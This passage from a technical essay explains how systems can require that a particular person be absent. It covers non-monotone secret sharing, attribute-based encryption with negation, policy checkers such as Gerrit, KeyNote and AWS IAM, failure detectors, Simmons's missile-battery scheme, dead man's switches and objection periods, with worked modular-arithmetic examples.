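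They also applied the result to ordinary secret sharing. A known transformation turns a paired scheme into a monotone scheme for a related policy, with shares of about the same size. This gave small shares for a family of 2^(2^(n/2)) monotone policies, some of which need exponentially large circuits to compute. The result refuted the belief that shares must be roughly as large as the shortest description of the policy. It did not refute the original conjecture about monotone policies, because most of them are outside this family.

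The new shares are still far too large for big groups to store. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent for ten thousand parties would fall from 10,000 to about 1,300, which would still mean shares of about 2^1,300 bits. In the directors' scheme, which uses the mask r, no share is larger than the secret.

### When both messages come out

With larger inputs, as with single bits, a second message from the same server can reveal the secret. As before, h(x) = 3x + 2 and the secret is 6. The second server's input is 4, so it sends the referee the number 6. The first server releases its messages for two inputs, 1 and 2. Neither equals 4, so the referee should learn nothing.

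The two messages are h(1) = 5 and h(2) = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. These two points determine the line. Its slope is 1 − 5 = −4, which is 3 modulo 7, and its height at zero is 5 − 3 = 2, so h(x) = 3x + 2. The referee then subtracts h(4) = 0 from 6 to get the secret. Applebaum and colleagues describe this failure in general terms and note that it occurs even though no pair of inputs meets the condition.

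The servers can prevent this leak by using more randomness. If they replace the line with a random quadratic, two messages from the first server no longer determine the mask at 4, although three would. Applebaum and colleagues give a general method that makes any such protocol safe for a limited number of messages from each server, but it makes the messages longer. They needed it to build smaller shares for ordinary access structures, where a group of parties sees messages for many inputs.

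This fix does not work for an absence condition, because it protects the secret only when none of the released inputs meets the condition. X has only two possible messages, "present" and "absent", and A and B need the "absent" one. If both are released, the referee can ignore the "present" message and finish the calculation as if X had stayed away. A longer message or a better-designed function cannot prevent this, because A and B must be able to succeed with the "absent" message.

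The protocol depends on someone choosing the right message for X and withholding the other. The theory assumes this happens, because it assumes that servers report their inputs honestly. Liu and colleagues suggest attribute-based encryption as a natural use for paired shares. In that setting, an authority issues each user's keys according to the user's labels, so users do not choose their own labels.

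## Encryption that tests for a missing attribute

With attribute-based encryption, nobody has to choose which shares to release. An *attribute* is a label such as a role, a country or a clearance. Amit Sahai and Brent Waters proposed the technique in 2005 as an alternative to a server that checks every request and must stay uncompromised. An encrypted file can be stored on a machine that nobody trusts.

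### Policies in keys and policies in messages

The technique has two forms. In the key-policy form, the sender attaches attributes to the encrypted message (the ciphertext), and an authority writes a policy into each user's key. The ciphertext-policy form reverses this, so the sender attaches the policy and the authority writes attributes into each key. In both forms, a key opens a message only if the attributes satisfy the policy.

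Ostrovsky, Sahai and Waters (2007), in *Attribute-Based Encryption with Non-Monotonic Access Structures*, illustrate the key-policy form with a university whose professors review each other's departments. A comment on the History department carries the attributes "History", "year=2007" and "dept-review". Bob, a biologist on the review panel, should be able to read this year's comments on every department except his own. His key therefore needs the policy

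year=2007 ∧ dept-review ∧ ¬Biology.

Earlier schemes could handle AND, OR and thresholds, but they had no satisfactory way to handle NOT.

Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other firms' sites, uses the ciphertext-policy form. It stores its customers' private keys in data centres around the world, and some customers want to limit where those keys can be used. Cloudflare's *A new, configurable and scalable version of Geo Key Manager* gives the policy "region: EU and (not country: FR)" for a customer who wants its key kept in the European Union but outside France. Each machine's own key carries the machine's region and country.

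### Writing "not Biology" on everything else

The simplest way to handle NOT is to add attributes that represent an absence. The comment on History would carry "not:Biology", and Bob's key would require that attribute. The policy is then monotone, so the older schemes can enforce it. These negative attributes serve the same purpose as the "absent" halves of paired shares.

Ostrovsky and colleagues found two faults in this solution. The comment on History would need a negative attribute for every other subject, from "not:Aeronautics" to "not:World Studies". The sender may also not know every subject. If the university later opens a department of otolaryngology, older comments lack "not:Otolaryngology", so a reviewer from the new department, whose key requires that attribute, cannot read them.

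In the ciphertext-policy form, the extra attributes go into the keys. *A Framework and Compact Constructions for Non-monotonic Attribute-Based Encryption* (Yamada, Attrapadung and colleagues, 2014) notes that this works well when there are few possible attributes but not when their number is exponentially large. If any string of eight letters can be an attribute, each key needs about 209 billion negative attributes.

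One advantage of explicit negative attributes is that forgetting one leads to a refusal, whereas in a scheme that infers absence from a missing attribute, the same kind of oversight grants access.

### Moving every NOT to a single attribute

The 2007 scheme first rewrites the policy so that NOT appears only in front of single attributes. De Morgan's laws turn ¬(Biology ∨ Chemistry) into ¬Biology ∧ ¬Chemistry. For thresholds, "not at least k of these n attributes" becomes "at least n − k + 1 of them missing". (The paper's appendix prints k + 1, which is right only when n = 2k.)

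The authority then treats "Biology" and "not Biology" as two separate parties and splits a master secret according to the formula, using the ordinary rules for AND and OR. Suppose the master secret is 7, modulo 11, and Bob's policy is just dept-review ∧ ¬Biology. The authority might assign 2 to "dept-review" and 5 to "not Biology", which add up to 7.

Bob's key contains both numbers in locked form. The 2 must unlock only for a message that carries "dept-review", which older schemes could already do. A new idea was needed to make the 5 unlock only for a message that does not carry "Biology".

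### The test

Ostrovsky and colleagues adapted a method that Moni Naor and Benny Pinkas had devised for cutting off individual subscribers to a broadcast. Every attribute becomes a number, and every message carries exactly d attributes. The authority picks a random polynomial q of degree d, which takes d + 1 points to determine. The message supplies one point for each of its d attributes, and the key supplies one at the attribute it negates. If the message lacks that attribute, the user has d + 1 different points and can work out q(0). Otherwise, the key's point duplicates one from the message, and the user has only d different points.

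Let "dept-review" be 3, "Biology" 4 and "History" 5, with d = 2 and

q(x) = 6 + x + x² (mod 11),

so that q(0) = 6. A comment on History carries attributes 3 and 5. It supplies q(3) = 18, which is 7, and q(5) = 36, which is 3.

Bob's key negates 4 and supplies q(4) = 26, which is 4. He now has three points, and the standard interpolation formula gives the height at zero as a weighted sum of their heights. The weights depend only on the positions 3, 4 and 5. For the point at 4, the weight is 3/(3 − 4) × 5/(5 − 4) = −15, and the other two are 10 and 6. The sum is

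10 × 7 − 15 × 4 + 6 × 3 = 28,

which is 6 modulo 11, as it should be.

A historian's key negates 5 and supplies q(5) = 3, which the message already supplies. The historian therefore has only two points, (3, 7) and (5, 3), which is one too few. As in Shamir's scheme, every value of q(0) remains equally likely. The formula also fails, because it would have to divide by 5 − 5.

The number of attributes on a message must equal d, the degree of the polynomial. With a quadratic, a message with three attributes would supply all three points needed, so every negation would succeed, while a message with only one attribute would make every negation fail. The sender therefore adds filler attributes to reach d. To avoid padding every message to the maximum length, Ostrovsky and colleagues suggest running parallel systems for 2, 4, 8 and so on attributes. Supporting messages with up to 1,024 attributes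 would require ten systems and ten copies of each user's key.

### Keeping the answer from being reused

In this simplified version, Bob could write down q(0) = 6 and use it later on comments about Biology. The real scheme prevents this by hiding the numbers in exponents. Anyone can compute gᵃ from a, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a from gᵃ when the numbers are large. Hidden numbers can still be added together and multiplied by known weights, which is all interpolation requires. An operation called a pairing can also multiply two hidden numbers, but only once, because the result lies in a different group.

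The sender picks a new random number s for every message, and the authority picks a random r for each negated attribute in each key. Users get each point of q only after it has been multiplied by both r and s. In this example, s = 3 and r = 2, so every point is multiplied by 6. Decryption then works as follows, with every number hidden in an exponent.

1. Bob's three heights, 7, 4 and 3, become 9, 2 and 7. The same weights give 10 × 9 − 15 × 2 + 6 × 7 = 102, which is 3. This equals r × s × q(0).
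2. Bob's key contains his share plus r, multiplied by q(0), which is (5 + 2) × 6 = 42, or 9. Pairing it with s gives 27, or 5.
3. Subtracting the 3 from the 5 leaves 2, which is his share of 5 multiplied by s × q(0).
4. The "dept-review" share of 2, multiplied in the same way, gives 36, or 3.
5. The two results add up to 5. This is the master secret 7 multiplied by s × q(0), and it is the value that the sender used to mask the message.

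Bob never learns his shares or the master secret. The next message has a different s, so his result is no use for it.

### Revoking a user's key

The same arithmetic can exclude people instead of subjects. If each number stands for a user, and each user's key negates that user's own number, then everyone except users 3 and 5 can read a message that lists 3 and 5. Cryptographers call this revocation. Attrapadung, Libert and de Panafieu, in *Expressive Key-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption with Constant-Size Ciphertexts*, describe it as the negative counterpart of broadcast encryption, in which the sender lists the people who may read the message. A revocation list can stay short even with millions of users, and people who join later can read the message without any change to it.

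Better revocation methods have led to better encryption schemes with negation. In 2010, Lewko, Sahai and Waters used one such method to build what Attrapadung and colleagues called the most efficient key-policy scheme with NOT to that date. Yamada and colleagues later generalized this connection. They defined systems with two types of key, one that opens a message if the holder's identity is on the message's list and one that opens it if the identity is not. They showed how to turn any such system that meets a certain technical condition into attribute-based encryption with negation.

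A revocation list protects only the messages that carry it. If the sender did not yet know that user 5 should be excluded, user 5 can read the message until somebody encrypts it again under a new list, and by then user 5 may have a copy.

### What current schemes cost

Negation is now efficient enough for everyday use. In the 2007 scheme, an ordinary attribute takes two pairings to decrypt and a negated one takes three. Attrapadung and colleagues reduced the overhead of a message to three group elements (the hidden numbers of the earlier example), regardless of how many attributes it carries, but their private keys are larger by a factor equal to the maximum number of attributes. Yamada and colleagues cut the overhead to two elements. They also built the first schemes with negation, in both forms, that limit neither the number of attributes nor how often one may appear in a policy, without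 relying on an idealised hash function in the key-policy case.

In *Portunus*, Ladd, Verma and colleagues (2023) describe the system that Cloudflare runs in more than 400 data centres. They compared it with RSA, a standard form of public-key encryption, in tests that used 50 attributes, far more than the system's policies normally use.

| | RSA-2048 | Cloudflare's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| User's secret key | 1,190 bytes | 23,546 bytes |
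| Overhead on a 23-byte message | 233 bytes | 19,475 bytes |
| Time to encrypt | 0.209 ms | 364 ms |
| Time to decrypt | 1.47 ms | 30.1 ms |

Cloudflare avoids most of this delay by using the slow scheme only for a small number of intermediate keys, which customers with the same policy share. A machine decrypts an intermediate key once, keeps it in memory, and uses it to decrypt customers' keys by a faster method.

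Recent work has concentrated on the authority, which in the usual design can issue itself a key for anything. One remedy is to divide the issuing of keys among several authorities. *ISABELLA* (Riepel, Venema and Verma, 2024) reports that the American standards institute NIST is working on standards for such schemes, and presents a general method for building them. *ABE Cubed* (Argo, Venema and colleagues, 2025) found that nobody had implemented a scheme combining several authorities with negation. It derived five new schemes of this kind from the work of Riepel and colleagues and developed a way to compare their speed.

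Another remedy is to have users generate their own keys and register them, so that no authority can read everyone's messages. Somebody still has to check that users register their true attributes. Rouselakis and Tomida (2026), in *Towards Practical Registered ABE*, built a scheme of this type that supports negation. Its public key and ciphertexts are about 7.5 kilobytes each, and decryption takes less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

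All these schemes rely on pairings, which a large quantum computer could break. *Ciphertext-Policy ABE for NC^1 Circuits with Constant-Size Ciphertexts from Succinct LWE* (2026) instead relies on a lattice problem, a type of problem that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. It expresses its policies with a non-monotone form of secret sharing.

### Why the impossibility proof does not apply

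A scheme that works by pooling members' shares cannot require X's absence, because a group that includes X can simply leave out X's share. Ostrovsky and colleagues mention this obstacle in their introduction. Their scheme avoids it because discarding an attribute makes decryption harder.

Suppose Bob tries to read a comment about Biology, which carries attributes 3 and 4. The message supplies points at 3 and 4, and his key supplies the point at 4 again. If he ignores the message's "Biology" attribute, he still has only those two points. He needs a third point, multiplied by the message's s, and only the sender knows s. In the ciphertext-policy form, the authority fixes the full set of attributes in the user's key, and the user gains nothing by deleting one, for the same reason.

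Bob might instead borrow part of somebody else's key. The authority prevents this by splitting the master secret separately for each user. Say the historian's key divides the secret, 7, into 3 for "dept-review" and 4 for "not History", while another user's key divides it into 6 for "year=2006" and 1 for "not Biology". Neither user can read this year's comment on History. The comment unlocks the historian's 3 and the other user's 1, but combining them gives 4 instead of 7.

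Users cannot combine their keys, so a group can read a message exactly when at least one member could read it alone. Adding a person therefore never stops the group from reading it. The policy is non-monotone in attributes but monotone in people, as the impossibility proof requires.

This also means that attribute-based encryption cannot by itself express "any two of A, B and C". For the directors who want to investigate X, a dealer would first have to split the secret, then encrypt each director's share under a policy such as "director, and not under investigation". Giving X no share would be simpler, so the encryption helps only if the dealer does not know who is under investigation and can leave the authority that issues the keys to decide.

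### Old keys and unseen company

A key records the attributes that the authority believed the holder had when it issued the key. Suppose X receives a key in January and comes under investigation in March. The authority can issue X a new key with the attribute "under investigation", but X still has the January key, which lacks it. X can use the old key to open a message that requires the attribute to be missing.

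Cloudflare's version of NOT solves part of this problem. Its attributes have a name and a value, such as "country: Japan", and a machine satisfies "country: not Japan" only if its key contains some other country. *Inside Geo Key Manager v2* (Cloudflare, 2023) paraphrases this as "I have a country, but it's definitely not Japan". Ladd and colleagues explain that under the more common version, a key with no country would also satisfy "country: not Japan". So whenever the authority introduced a new attribute name, every key it had already issued would satisfy any negation of it. Under Cloudflare's version, those keys fail until the authority replaces them.

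The rule matters even more when several authorities each issue part of a user's key. A user who expects an unwelcome attribute from one authority could avoid it by not collecting that part. This does not help if the policy requires the user to have some value under that attribute's name.

Neither version handles a value that changes after a key is issued. If X's January key contains "status: clear", it still does in March, even if X's status has changed. When a data centre's attributes change, Cloudflare therefore issues new keys and then rotates the whole system. The authority generates a new master key, gives every machine a new key, and encrypts the intermediate keys again, so the old machine keys cannot decrypt the new ciphertexts. But an attacker who has already extracted an intermediate key can keep using it, even for newly uploaded customer keys, until Cloudflare replaces that key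 as well.

Reissuing keys, however often, does not let the scheme detect who is in the room. A director with a valid key can decrypt a file while X reads over their shoulder, or send X the decrypted text. The scheme could test for X's presence only if someone recorded it as an attribute. For example, a secretary could encrypt the file for each meeting with the attendees' names as its attributes, and the directors' keys could require that "X" not be among them. The keys would then fail to decrypt the file whenever the secretary listed X, but they would still decrypt it if X listened in unnoticed.

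## Policy checkers and the problem of missing information

Most organisations enforce their approval rules with a *policy checker*, a trusted program, device or official that collects approvals, compares them with the policy, and then acts or refuses. Approvers never hold the secret, so A and B have nothing to pool, and the checker can refuse a request because X's name is on it. But everyone has to trust the checker and the information it receives.

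### A code change in Gerrit

Software teams use Gerrit, an open-source program, to review changes to their code before merging them. Gerrit's *Submit Requirements* documents the rules that a team can set. One of its examples is

`label:Code-Review=MAX,user=non_uploader AND -label:Code-Review=MIN`

Reviewers score each change from −2 to +2. MAX means +2, MIN means −2, and the minus sign before the second label means NOT. The rule therefore requires a +2 from someone other than the change's uploader, and no −2 from anyone. Suppose P uploads a change, and A and X review it.

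1. P logs in and uploads the change. Gerrit records P as the uploader.
2. P votes +2. Gerrit evaluates the rule, as it does after every update, and finds no +2 that counts.
3. A votes +2. The rule now holds, and Gerrit would accept a request to merge the change.
4. Before anybody makes that request, X votes −2. The rule fails again, and Gerrit refuses to merge the change while that vote stands.

The two halves of the rule match two of the three meanings of "absent", because one ignores P's consent and the other requires that nobody has objected. An administrator could get closer to the third meaning by adding a clause that no +2 comes from X. This is possible because Gerrit's rules use the same syntax as its search box, which can look up votes by the voter's name. The resulting rule is non-monotone, because A's approval is enough alone but not together with X's. X could therefore also block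 a change by approving it.

X can still take part without voting, because A, B and X can agree on a decision beforehand and then have only A and B vote. Leaving out X's signature defeats the rule just as discarding X's share defeats a scheme with pooled shares.

Gerrit lets administrators define an override to the rule for emergencies or for a trusted automated account, and a user with the right permission can push a change into the project without review. Project owners can also rewrite the rule, so if X is an owner, X can remove the exclusion.

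### What a list of approvals proves

Even the simple rule that requesters may not approve their own requests depends on who counts as the requester. A code change can have an author, who wrote it, an owner, who opened it for review, and an uploader, who sent in the latest version. A developer's note in Gerrit's *Review Labels* explains why one version of the rule excludes the uploader. If it excluded only the author, people could copy somebody else's change, upload the copy and approve it. If it excluded only the owner, they could upload their own code to somebody else's change and approve it. A stricter Gerrit option excludes the uploader, the author and the committer (who recorded the change in the version history). This option applies only to the latest version's contributors, so a person who wrote an earlier version may still approve.

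GitHub, a website that hosts code, has to check who requested a change as well as who wrote it, because its AI agent Copilot writes changes on request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a user assigns Copilot a task and then approves the result, that approval does not count toward the required number. GitHub can apply this rule because the user assigned the task through GitHub. If the user had written the change with another AI tool and a colleague had uploaded it, GitHub's records would show only the colleague. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approvals count (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This setting is off by default. When it is on, a rule that requires one approval besides the requester's no longer guarantees that a second person has looked at the change.

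A digital signature identifies a key, and one person can hold several keys. *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2* (Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1999) describes a general-purpose checker that applications can consult before acting. KeyNote can identify people by their public keys, and one of the paper's examples gives the same person three. That person could get around a policy that excluded one of the keys by signing with another, and could alone satisfy a policy that required any two of the three.

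A key can also change hands. If A lends X its key, X's signature looks exactly like A's. A list of valid signatures shows which keys were used, but not who used them or who advised the signers.

### When leaving something out helps

A checker often works with incomplete information. KeyNote relies on credentials, which are signed statements that give a key some authority, and credentials can get lost. Blaze and colleagues therefore made monotonicity a design rule, which means that removing a credential can never change KeyNote's answer from "reject" to "approve". A network failure may block a legitimate action but cannot cause a dangerous one to be approved. The part of a credential that names the approved keys allows AND, OR and thresholds such as "any two of these six managers", but it has no NOT operator.

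The guarantee covers only credentials. Each request also carries attributes that describe the action, such as an amount in dollars, and policies can use NOT in conditions on those attributes. KeyNote treats a missing attribute as an empty string, so if a policy requires that "status" not equal "under investigation", a request that leaves out the status will pass. The list of keys that signed the request is also an attribute, so a KeyNote policy could require that X's key not be on it.

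Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, devised a test for this weakness. Write q ⊑ q′ if the request q′ contains all the information in q and possibly more, and rank "refuse" below "permit". A policy language is *safe* if, for every policy p,

q ⊑ q′ implies p(q) ≤ p(q′).

A policy language is safe if it is monotone in facts rather than people. Adding facts to a request may turn a refusal into a permit but never a permit into a refusal. Nobody gains undue access in a safe language as long as everything in the request is true, whereas an unsafe language also requires the request to be complete.

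Tschantz and Krishnamurthi proved that even a simplified form of XACML, a standard policy language, is unsafe. Their example has two rules for access to a log, and the first one that applies determines the outcome. Rule 1 refuses anyone with the role of doctor, and rule 2 permits everyone. If a doctor's request leaves out the role, rule 1 does not apply and rule 2 permits access. The policy contains no NOT, but putting a refusal before a general permission has the same effect.

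Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has the same feature. Its *IAM JSON policy elements* warns that a condition requiring a value not to match is true when the value is missing. So a rule that admits every account whose status tag is not "under investigation" also admits accounts with no status tag. Refusal rules can also fail when information is missing. In one of AWS's examples, a rule blocks copying files if the request is marked as coming over an insecure connection, but it does not apply if the mark is missing.

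Some languages based on formal logic avoid the problem by treating "not a doctor" as true only if it follows from the request and the policy. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi proved two of them safe. But a request may then have to list many things the person is not, like the explicit "not:Biology" labels in encryption, and the checker will sometimes be unable to decide. It can then ask for the missing fact, so the system need not collect every fact in advance.

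### Refusing when the answer is unknown

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi were mainly concerned with systems that fail to gather all the facts. In *PTaCL*, Crampton and Morisset (2012) considered users who hide facts. In their policy language, a test on an attribute returns unknown, rather than yes or no, if the request does not contain the attribute. The checker then works out the decision for both yes and no, keeps every possible result, and permits access only if "permit" is the only one.

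When a request for the log doesn't include the person's role, the result should be "refuse" if the person is a doctor and "permit" otherwise. Since both are possible, the checker refuses.

| The person's roles | Roles in the request | Original policy | Refusing when unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | permit | permit |
| doctor | doctor | refuse | refuse |
| doctor | none | permit | refuse |
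| nurse | none | permit | refuse |
| doctor and researcher | researcher | permit | permit |

The repair stops the doctor who hides their role, but it also locks out a nurse whose role the system failed to look up. Crampton and Morisset's method limits such refusals to cases where the missing fact could change the decision, so a person with no listed role could still open a public document.

They also proved that the repair works under one assumption, namely that hiding a fact can change the result of a test only to "unknown", never from yes to no or from no to yes. Let D(q) be the set of possible decisions on a request q, and let q′ be the same request with some facts removed. Under the assumption,

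D(q) ⊆ D(q′).

If D(q′) contains only "permit", then so does D(q). Anyone who gets in while hiding a fact would therefore also have got in with the full request.

The assumption fails in the last row of the table. A person with two roles can hide "doctor" and show only the other, which changes the test for "doctor" from yes to no. In Crampton and Morisset's example, company A opens its confidential files to its employees unless they also work for its competitor, B. Someone who works for both can leave B out of a request that still names an employer.

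Crampton and Morisset found this kind of hiding hard to detect. One remedy is to fetch the attributes from a server that always returns either all of a person's roles or none. The other is to write policies in a restricted language where hiding some values gives no advantage, but it excludes the standard ways of combining rules, such as letting any refusal override a permission.

Some working systems use simpler versions of the repair. An AWS policy can include a separate test that the tag exists, much as Cloudflare's encryption requires a machine to have a country attribute before it can satisfy "not Japan". Gerrit lets a team require a vote from every human reviewer. A change with no human reviewers would satisfy a literal reading of that rule, so Gerrit makes the rule fail in that case.

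An absence condition is open to partial hiding if the checker works from a list of participants. A list that names A and B looks complete whether or not X also took part, so refusing empty lists does not help. In a better design, the checker requires a single answer to whether X is taking part in this decision. A trusted body provides it in a signed, dated statement of absence, and the checker refuses the request if the statement is missing. The policy is then "two of A, B and C, and a valid statement of absence". It contains no NOT, so withholding information can only lead to a refusal, and KeyNote could enforce it using credentials alone. The trusted body still has to find out whether X is absent, as the custodian did in the scheme with paired shares.

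### Why organisations still want negation

A designer could avoid these problems by never using negation, but some ordinary rules need it. Banks and armies have long required two people for sensitive tasks, a principle known as *separation of duty*. In its basic form it requires at least k different people, which is a monotone rule. Li and Wang, in *Beyond Separation of Duty*, point out that a slightly richer rule, "this task requires two accountants", can mean three things:

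- exactly two people, both accountants;
- at least two accountants, and anyone else who wants to join;
- two or more people, all of them accountants.

Only the version that lets anyone join is monotone. Adding a third accountant breaks the rule that there be exactly two, and adding a colleague from sales breaks the rule that everyone be an accountant. A threshold cannot express either of these two rules.

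Li and Wang designed an algebra that can state all three. The symbol ⊗ joins two requirements that different people must meet, and ⁺ means one or more people who all meet a requirement. Everybody in the group must be there to meet some part of the rule. The directors' policy then becomes

{A, B, C} ⊗ {A, B, C}⁺,

or one director together with one or more other directors. Among A, B, C and X, only the four groups that F allows satisfy this expression. It would also exclude any other outsider. If other people may attend, the policy can instead use the term ¬{X}, which works as a blacklist.

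Li and Wang describe two ways of enforcing such rules. *Static* enforcement distributes permissions in advance, so that every group with enough permissions to do the task satisfies the policy. This works only for monotone policies, because a group that has all the permissions still has them when X joins. *Dynamic* enforcement keeps a record of who has carried out each step. Before each new step, the checker works out whether the people involved so far, plus the newcomer, could still end up as an allowed group.

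Suppose A has prepared a payment and X tries to approve it. The policy forbids every group that contains X, so the checker rejects X's approval, and B can still approve the payment. Checking a complicated policy this way can take too long, and Li and Wang note that organisations usually constrain the separate steps of a task instead.

The record has to be complete, because the policy can allow {A, B} while forbidding {A, B, X}. This is a reasonable requirement for events on the checker's own server. Gerrit can reliably apply a rule about who uploaded a change or voted on it, since nobody can do either without using Gerrit. Negation is much riskier when the facts come from the person who wants access, or from a conversation that left no record. A designer who needs an absence condition in these cases should require a positive statement from someone who has checked, and accept that the system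 will sometimes refuse a legitimate request. The resulting delays may do more harm than the rule prevents when the requests are for routine payments, but a day's delay in opening a file on a director under investigation does less harm than letting the director read it.

### Proving which checker is running

Blaze and colleagues stress that KeyNote is only advisory. An application can send it false attributes or ignore its result, and someone could replace the checker with a program that approves everything. Hardware attestation helps detect such a replacement.

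1. A key-holder sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. A chip in the machine computes a fingerprint of the program that the machine has loaded.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a key that never leaves it.
4. The key-holder verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved checker.

The random number stops the machine from replaying an old answer. If the fingerprint is wrong, A and B can withhold their approvals. They can also arrange for the machine to receive the key that authorises the action only after it proves it is running the approved program. An operator then cannot gain the power to act just by installing a different checker.

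The fingerprint must cover the policy as well as the program. Gerrit, for instance, stores its rules in a project's configuration file, so the same program runs with or without a clause that excludes X. The key-holders also need to trust the chip's manufacturer and to check the approved program for errors and overrides, because the chip will also sign the fingerprint of a faulty program.

Even if its program is sound and its policy is right, the checker can act only on the information it receives. If a secretary leaves X off the attendance list, the checker approves the request, and the chip produces the same fingerprint as it would for an accurate list.

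## Timeouts, objection periods and expiring licences

Silence from X is the easiest evidence of X's absence to obtain. A policy checker can wait until a deadline and treat X as absent if no message from X has arrived, so no trusted body has to check. But silence has several possible causes, and an attacker can produce it on purpose.

### Absent, slow or cut off

Suppose A and B may act only if X is dead. In one case, X dies at noon. In another, X is alive and sends a message at noon, but the network delays it. Until the message arrives, A and B see the same thing in both cases, so any rule they follow gives the same answer in both. If the network can delay a message for any length of time, no waiting period is long enough to establish that X is dead, because X's message may still arrive after the period ends.

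Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, considered computers that must agree on a single bit over a network that delivers every message exactly once, but with no limit on the delay. The computers have no synchronised clocks, and one of them may stop without warning. For every protocol that could end in either answer, they construct a run in which the computers never decide. This happens even though no computer stops in that run, because the protocol has to allow for the possibility that one might.

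A deadline therefore works only if somebody can guarantee a limit on message delay. If X sends a signal every hour, no message takes more than ten minutes, and both clocks run at the same rate, then more than 70 minutes of silence means X has stopped sending. A broken cable or an attacker can make the ten-minute assumption false.

Many real systems start with a guess and correct it. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes computers that regularly send each other "is-alive" messages. If a message is late, the computer waiting for it adds the sender to a list of suspects. If the message then arrives, the computer removes the sender and allows more time in future. The paper's algorithms are designed so that wrong suspicions may prevent the computers from ever reaching a decision but never cause them to reach conflicting ones. A and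 B have no such protection if they open a confidential file because they wrongly believe that X is dead.

Chandra and Toueg also mention an older system, Isis, which forced any computer under suspicion to shut down, making the suspicion true. An organisation can do something similar by suspending X's access as soon as X misses a deadline. X then can't vote or log in, although X may still be in the room. Anyone who can delay X's messages can get X suspended.

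### The missile battery

Simmons (1989), in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, describes a missile battery with twelve officers. In peacetime they must not be able to launch without a code from their superior commander, even if all twelve believe they should. But an enemy could then disable the battery by destroying the commander's headquarters before the code goes out, which Simmons calls a decapitation attack. Ideally, the officers could launch without the code if the commander were dead, but not otherwise.

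The commander could release the code as soon as an attack seemed likely, but the battery would then have full control during the alert, when the fear of an improper launch is greatest. Simmons therefore wanted any launch to require two of the twelve officers. The commander could split the code among them when the alert began, but would then have to send twelve secret numbers over congested or damaged networks, and the officers would have to handle long, unfamiliar codes in a crisis.

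Simmons solves this by handing out the twelve shares in peacetime and holding back one more number. Until the commander sends that number, all twelve officers together know no more about the launch code than an outsider does. Once it arrives, any two of them can launch.

In one version, the shares protect the key to a cipher, and the commander holds back the encrypted launch code. A small example uses the thirteen numbers from 0 to 12, which leaves one point on the line for each officer. Suppose the launch code is 7 and the key is 5. On the line 5 + 4x, officer 1 gets 9 and officer 3 gets 17, which is 4 modulo 13. The commander keeps the encrypted code, which is 7 + 5 = 12.

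When the commander sends the 12, officers 1 and 3 enter their shares. Their two points give the key, 5, as in Shamir's scheme, and the launch code is 12 − 5 = 7. Without the 12, the officers could still have found the key, but all thirteen launch codes would have remained equally likely. (Simmons proposed DES, a standard cipher of the time, where this example uses addition.)

If the alert passes, the commander has to take the power back. The officers will still know the 12, so the launch code must change. It could change every day, or the missile's controller could store a list of codes and move to the next one when it receives a recall order. The controller would then display a number that it produces only after a recall, so the commander can confirm that the recall worked. If the next code is 3, the next activating number is 3 + 5 = 8, and the officers keep their old shares. The calculation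 has to take place inside the controller, because an officer who learned the key could use the 8 alone.

The commander's number keeps the policy monotone, as the mask r does in the directors' scheme. The system does not have to detect whether the commander is alive, because the commander makes that judgement in advance, based on a warning.

### Acting on silence

A dead man's switch acts when a person stops giving a signal. On a train, for example, the brakes come on if the driver lets go of a handle. At the missile battery, such a switch would give any two officers control if headquarters stopped signalling. The table compares the switch with Simmons's scheme and the ideal policy.

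| Situation | Ideal policy | Simmons's scheme | Dead man's switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander alive, no alert | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Commander alive, scheme activated | blocked | allowed | blocked |
| Commander dead, scheme activated | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Commander dead, no warning | allowed | blocked | allowed |
| Commander alive but cut off, no activation | blocked | blocked | allowed |

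The switch differs from the ideal policy in only one row, but two officers who want to launch can create that situation by cutting a cable.

Random faults are much easier to guard against. Suppose X sends a signal every hour, the network loses 1% of signals at random, and the switch acts after three misses in a row. The chance of losing any three given signals is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. A year contains about 8,760 such three-signal windows, so the switch goes off by mistake about 0.009 times a year, or once in 114 years. If it acted after two misses, there would be about 0.9 mistakes a year. Waiting for the third miss makes the switch slower, and when X really does stop, it takes between two and three hours to act.

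These figures assume that losses are independent. One three-hour power cut a year would raise the rate from 0.009 to about one. An attacker who can block the channel can set off the switch at will by stopping three signals in a row. Signatures don't prevent this, because the attacker is blocking signals, not forging them. (Signed and dated signals do prevent the opposite fraud, in which somebody replays old signals to hide X's death.) Sending each signal by several routes makes blocking harder, if the routes don't share a cable or a power supply.

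A rule that gives A and B more power when X is silent gives them a reason to silence X. They might jam X's telephone, lock X's account or do something worse. An ordinary threshold scheme gives them no such reason, because losing X's share never makes it easier for the others to act.

### Objection periods

An objection period gives X notice before the others act. A typical rule lets A and B act after 48 hours unless X has objected. Here "absent" has its second meaning, that X has not objected.

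The rule fails if the notice never reaches X, if X's objection never reaches the checker, or if X is too ill to reply. A and B can also send the notice on the first day of X's holiday, or bury it among a hundred harmless ones. The checker could start the objection period only when X acknowledges the notice, so that X would know about the proposal before any silence counted. But X could then veto every decision by withholding acknowledgement.

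In *Paralysis Proofs*, Zhang, Daian and colleagues (2019) designed an objection period for shared cryptocurrency accounts, where one lost key can freeze the money permanently. In their example, three people hold 5,000 bitcoin and all three must sign to spend it. If one of them, X, disappears, the other two should be able to take over. X can easily prove availability by signing a fresh message, but X's absence is hard to prove, especially if the other two are trying to block X's network access.

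In a simple design, a secure machine would send member X a challenge and remove X if no reply came in time. Zhang and colleagues reject this because the other members could delay the reply. They use Bitcoin's public ledger to carry X's reply instead.

1. A and B ask the machine to remove X. It gives them two signed transactions.
2. The first sets aside a tiny sum, 0.00001 bitcoin. X can spend this sum at once, but the machine's key can spend it only after the ledger has grown by 144 blocks, which takes about a day.
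3. If X is still there, X spends the tiny sum, and this counts as an objection.
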